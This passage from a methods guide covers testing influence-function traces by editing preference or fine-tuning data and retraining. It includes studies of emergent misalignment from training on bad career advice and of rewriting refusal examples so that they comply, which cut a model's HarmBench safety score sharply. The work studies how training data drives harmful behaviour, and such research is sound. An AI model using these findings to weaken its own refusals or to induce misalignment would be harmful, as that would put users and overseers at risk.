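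### A retraining protocol

The investigator should write down the prediction before training: which pairs to edit, how, and which way the result should move. If the flagged set is $F$ and the dataset has $n$ pairs, removing the set should change component $k$ by about

$$\widehat{\Delta m_k} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in F} I_{jk}.$$

The sum ignores interactions between pairs, so its sign is more reliable than its size. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested influence scores for grammar by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, but warns that this validation does not mean the scores predict the size of retraining's effect.

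Every run starts from the same SFT checkpoint with the same settings. One run uses the unedited data as a baseline, because the published DPO model may differ from a new run for reasons unrelated to the edit. Reshuffling the data can also cause differences between runs, so Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the order fixed in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. A sensible compromise for DPO is to use one order for the edited run and its controls, then repeat the whole comparison with other orders.

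| Edit to the flagged pairs | Expected effect if they caused the behaviour | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | Weaker behaviour | Remove as many other pairs |
| Swap their labels | Weaker still | Swap as many other labels |
| Randomise their labels | About the same as removal | Randomise as many other labels |
| Repeat them | Stronger behaviour | Repeat as many other pairs |

The third edit randomises only the flagged labels, which keeps all the text in training but cancels most of the preference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did something similar to a whole dataset, repeating DPO on 5,000 pairs with each label swapped at a probability of 50%, and again with every label swapped. If randomising the flagged labels weakens the behaviour as much as deleting the pairs does, the behaviour came from the labels rather than from exposure to the text.

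Each edit needs two kinds of control. In the first, the same edit is made to random pairs, which shows the effect of training on less data or noisier labels. This control is easy to beat because a random sample probably contains few pairs about the behaviour. In the second, harder control, the edit is made to unflagged pairs, each matched to a flagged pair with a similar topic, similar response lengths and the same kind of contrast, such as compliance chosen over refusal. Matching matters because, as Sindlinger and colleagues explain, an example can score highly for sharing a feature with the test query that merely tends to occur alongside the property of interest. If removing the matched pairs works just as well, the scores are no more useful than a search by topic.

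Training one model per condition is rarely enough. Paulo and colleagues measured misalignment from 440 answers per model. At a true rate of 45%, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points for each model and about 3.4 for the difference between two models, so a real drop of 5 points could easily go undetected. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, combining four initialisations with three orderings of the data, which reduces the sampling error of the difference to about 1 point.

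The investigator also needs separate prompts for computing the scores, for choosing settings such as the layer or the number of pairs to remove, and for the final measurement. Paulo and colleagues checked for leakage by computing scores from half of their 44 questions and testing on all of them, and the results followed the same pattern. Testing only on the unused half would have been a stricter check.

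The protocol should measure general ability because a badly trained model can look like a successful repair. In Rosser and Lee's experiments on OLMo 3, fine-tuning largely failed with one filter, and the model scored like its untuned predecessor on every behaviour. As a result, the filter seemed to stop the model from mentioning ethical frameworks.

### Testing the behaviour and the component together

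A joint trace, which links a behaviour to both preference pairs and an internal component, predicts that editing the pairs will change both the behaviour and the component. Suppose DPO lowers a model's average projection onto a refusal direction from 5.0 to 3.0 and raises its compliance with harmful requests to 60%. The investigator removes the flagged pairs and retrains, and the projection is now 4.2 and compliance is 25%. As a control, the investigator removes matched pairs instead, and the projection is 3.1 and compliance is 57%. Both predictions held, because removing the flagged pairs changed both measures much more than removing the matched pairs did.

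| Behaviour | Component | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The trace has the right pairs and may have the right component |
| Changes | Stays the same | The pairs matter, but they act through another part of the model |
| Stays the same | Changes | The pairs moved the component, but something else sustains the behaviour |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The pairs are wrong, or other pairs teach the same thing |

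Removing preference pairs and retraining may change both the component and the behaviour without the component causing the change in behaviour. For example, removing pairs that reward compliance could strengthen a refusal direction and separately reduce compliance. The investigator can check by patching the component's activation from the DPO model trained on all the pairs into the retrained one. If the old behaviour returns, the component accounts for at least part of the effect.

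A component may seem unchanged because it was measured badly. Bhalla and colleagues' steering repair weakened a model's response to the original refusal vector, but a vector recomputed from the trained model had lost less of its effect. Part of the apparent weakening was therefore a change in the vector's direction. Investigators should recompute the vector in every retrained model and report results for both the original and recomputed vectors.

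If the component changes but the behaviour doesn't, another component may have taken over its function. Other heads did this when Chen and colleagues weakened one induction head in a Pythia model.

No published study of preference pairs appears to have made and tested both predictions. Goodfire measured harmful responses and general ability after retraining OLMo 2, but did not report a measurement of the behaviour vector. Bhalla and colleagues came closer. After several repairs, including data filtering, they measured both how often the models refused and how strongly they responded to the refusal vector. But they had not predicted from particular pairs how much that response should change, and their successful predictions of feature changes were for the dataset as a whole.

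### Deleting influential examples and rewriting them

The best-controlled recent evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, and some of it is discouraging. Luo and colleagues studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 examples from OLMo 2's supervised data. For each model, they used EK-FAC to score every example by how much it raised the likelihood of abstaining on 300 separate questions. They then edited the 1,600 examples (2.5%) at either end of the ranking. In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines. In one at the bottom, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the response compares them with confidence.

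Deleting the examples or doubling their weight gave unstable results that did not reliably beat the same edit to random examples. Sometimes abstention changed in the wrong direction. Changing the examples' weights further, or editing 800 or 3,200 examples instead, produced no consistent trend.

The team then kept the selected prompts but replaced the responses with stock sentences for declining to answer. The table shows how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions.

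| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replacing the responses with ones that agreed to answer had the opposite effect, and editing more examples generally made either effect larger. The models' precision usually fell as they refused more often, so some of the additional refusals were mistakes. The smallest model's scores on general tests changed little. Its mathematics score fell slightly, but this also happened when the team rewrote random examples.

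In a test on safety refusals, deleting examples had little effect, whether they supposedly encouraged refusal or discouraged it. OLMo2-7B scored 84.1% on HarmBench, where higher is safer, and deleting either group lowered the score to 82.5%. Rewriting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal so that they complied instead lowered it to 41.6%, compared with 63.1% for rewriting random examples. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, however, the two rewrites gave similar scores, 33.4% for the refusal examples and 34.6% for the random ones.

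These results support using influence scores to choose where to edit, but they are much weaker evidence about what caused the original behaviour. Deleting an example removes its contribution to training, while rewriting it also adds a new contribution that depends mostly on the new response. Rewriting responses at both ends of the ranking as abstentions made the models abstain more, so an example could be a good place to edit whether its original response had helped or hurt. The scores apparently identified prompts where training the model to abstain would carry over to other unanswerable questions.

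A random control cannot fully test that explanation, because most random prompts have answers. Luo and colleagues also used a probe for unanswerability to select prompts. Rewriting the responses to these prompts to comply worked about as well as when prompts were selected by influence scores. Rewriting them to abstain worked less well, perhaps because many of the responses already abstained. A closer control would use unanswerable prompts whose original responses gave a confident answer.

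Swapping labels is the nearest equivalent in DPO. So for OLMo 2, the reduction from deleting pairs is better evidence about the cause than the larger reduction from swapping their labels.

### Raising and lowering misalignment with bad advice

Paulo and colleagues had more success with deletion. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and used another model to judge its answers to questions about medical emergencies, arguments with partners, how it would rule the world and other subjects.

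To calculate influence, they sampled answers from the misaligned model and weighted each by how its alignment score compared with the average for the same question. Above-average and below-average answers therefore counted in opposite directions, which canceled out much of what the answers shared, such as being written in English.

| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
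| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |

Selecting a small training set produced larger differences. Training on one 5% subset of the data gave up to 60% misaligned answers, while another 5% subset gave only 20%. Repeating some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference to the filtering results. Gradient similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC.

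The least influential examples may have taught the model less. A model trained on only the lowest-ranked 20% gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. The scores measured both how well an example taught the narrow task and how far its effects spread.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Paulo and colleagues removed eight times the share of data that Luo and colleagues did, and misalignment fell by only 5 points. If the effect shrank in proportion, removing 2.5% would lower misalignment by about 0.6 points, which would be very hard to detect. Removing the most influential 2.5% should lower it more, but perhaps not by much. Paulo and colleagues also averaged over 12 runs, whereas Luo and colleagues plot confidence intervals only for their random sets.

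The datasets also differ. OLMo 3 gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on the bad advice, so nearly all the misalignment came from the examples under study. The OLMo 2 data is a broad mixture, so a model can learn when to decline from many other examples. Deletion should work best when the fine-tuning data created the behaviour and the investigator can remove a substantial share of the examples that teach it. Most preference datasets are broad mixtures, so results should be closer to those of Luo and colleagues unless the behaviour is unusual and new.

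### Signs of an unreliable trace

An investigator can find some problems before deleting data and retraining. If a ranking changes a lot when the original training is repeated, it is a poor basis for deleting data. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores for the same model trained with different seeds. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice.

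Agreement on the top-ranked examples matters more than agreement over the whole dataset. In Luo and colleagues' study, the two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their top 1,600 examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But 12.5% to 15.2% of Gemma's bottom 1,600 appeared among the top examples of the other three models. The predicted effect of those examples had opposite signs in different models.

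To test a DPO trace, an investigator can train two models with different seeds, score the pairs with both and see which pairs stay near the top. Comparing several checkpoints of one run would also reveal the reversals that Lee and colleagues found in small models. But stability is only a minimum requirement. A ranking that mostly reflects response length will be very stable because the lengths are the same in every run.

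A trace is also suspect if its top examples share the query's wording and little else. Kowal and colleagues designed their concept targets partly to reduce this problem. It may be less severe in large models, since *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites earlier work in which influential examples for larger models shared fewer words with the query.

The investigator can also rank the pairs with BM25, a standard keyword search that Sindlinger and colleagues use as a baseline. If this ranking is nearly the same as the gradient-based one, the gradients have added little. Another check is to paraphrase the test prompts and score the pairs again. Sindlinger and colleagues also subtract the influence on an incorrect sentence from the influence on a correct one that differs only in the property under study. For refusal, the investigator could compare a refusal with a compliant answer to the same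 prompt.

The third problem appears only after retraining, when the behaviour returns because many other examples also teach it. Rosser and Lee found that fewer than 0.2% of their documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Yet removing 10% of the data did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid, whichever of their methods chose what to remove. Training on coding problems alone also increased, to some extent, six of the seven behaviours they studied, all except refusal.

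If removing the flagged pairs does not stop the behaviour, the trace may have picked the wrong pairs or found only some of the right ones. Adding the flagged pairs to a dataset that does not produce the behaviour helps to tell which. Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked 25% of examples for refusal to the coding data, and refusals returned. If removal fails but addition produces the behaviour, other pairs probably teach it too. If neither has an effect, the flagged pairs are probably wrong. The addition also needs a matched control, because almost any conversational data might bring out a behaviour that the model already had.

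### When full retraining costs too much

Retraining took more time and money than any other part of Rosser and Lee's project, even though they scaled down the original training to a LoRA adapter trained on a 1% sample of the data. The resulting model gave a usable answer as an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. A scaled-down run can test a trace only if it reproduces the change under investigation, so investigators should check that first.

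Using a smaller model can also reduce the compute needed. Luo and colleagues selected examples with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, then rewrote them in the training data of the other three models. This generally still had much more effect than rewriting random examples. But when Paulo and colleagues filtered data, scores from other models usually worked less well than a model's own. A small model may therefore be good enough for finding examples to edit, but it is a weaker test of which pairs caused a change in a large model.

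An investigator with a short list of flagged pairs can train the SFT checkpoint on only those pairs and compare the result with training on a matched set. This tests whether the pairs can produce the behaviour and the internal change, but not whether training on the full dataset would have produced both without them. One pass over 3,000 of the 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs would take less than 1% of the original training compute. A single simulated step on the flagged pairs takes even less compute and can reveal a score with the wrong sign, but it can't show what happens over a whole run.

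One set of retraining runs can be used to test several traces. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses 100 published runs of GPT-2, each trained on a different random half of a dataset, so testing another attribution method doesn't require training another model. Each method predicts the result of a run by adding up its scores for the examples used in that run, and the linear datamodeling score measures how well these predictions correlate with the actual results. With preference data, a team could record the behaviour and many internal measurements in every run, then test both predictions of a joint trace for dozens of components.

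Random halves work poorly for rare causes, however. If only 100 pairs matter, a random half contains about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of 5, so the behaviour will hardly differ between runs. The team would do better to keep or drop whole groups of similar pairs. Otherwise, a low correlation may mean only that there was almost no variation to predict.
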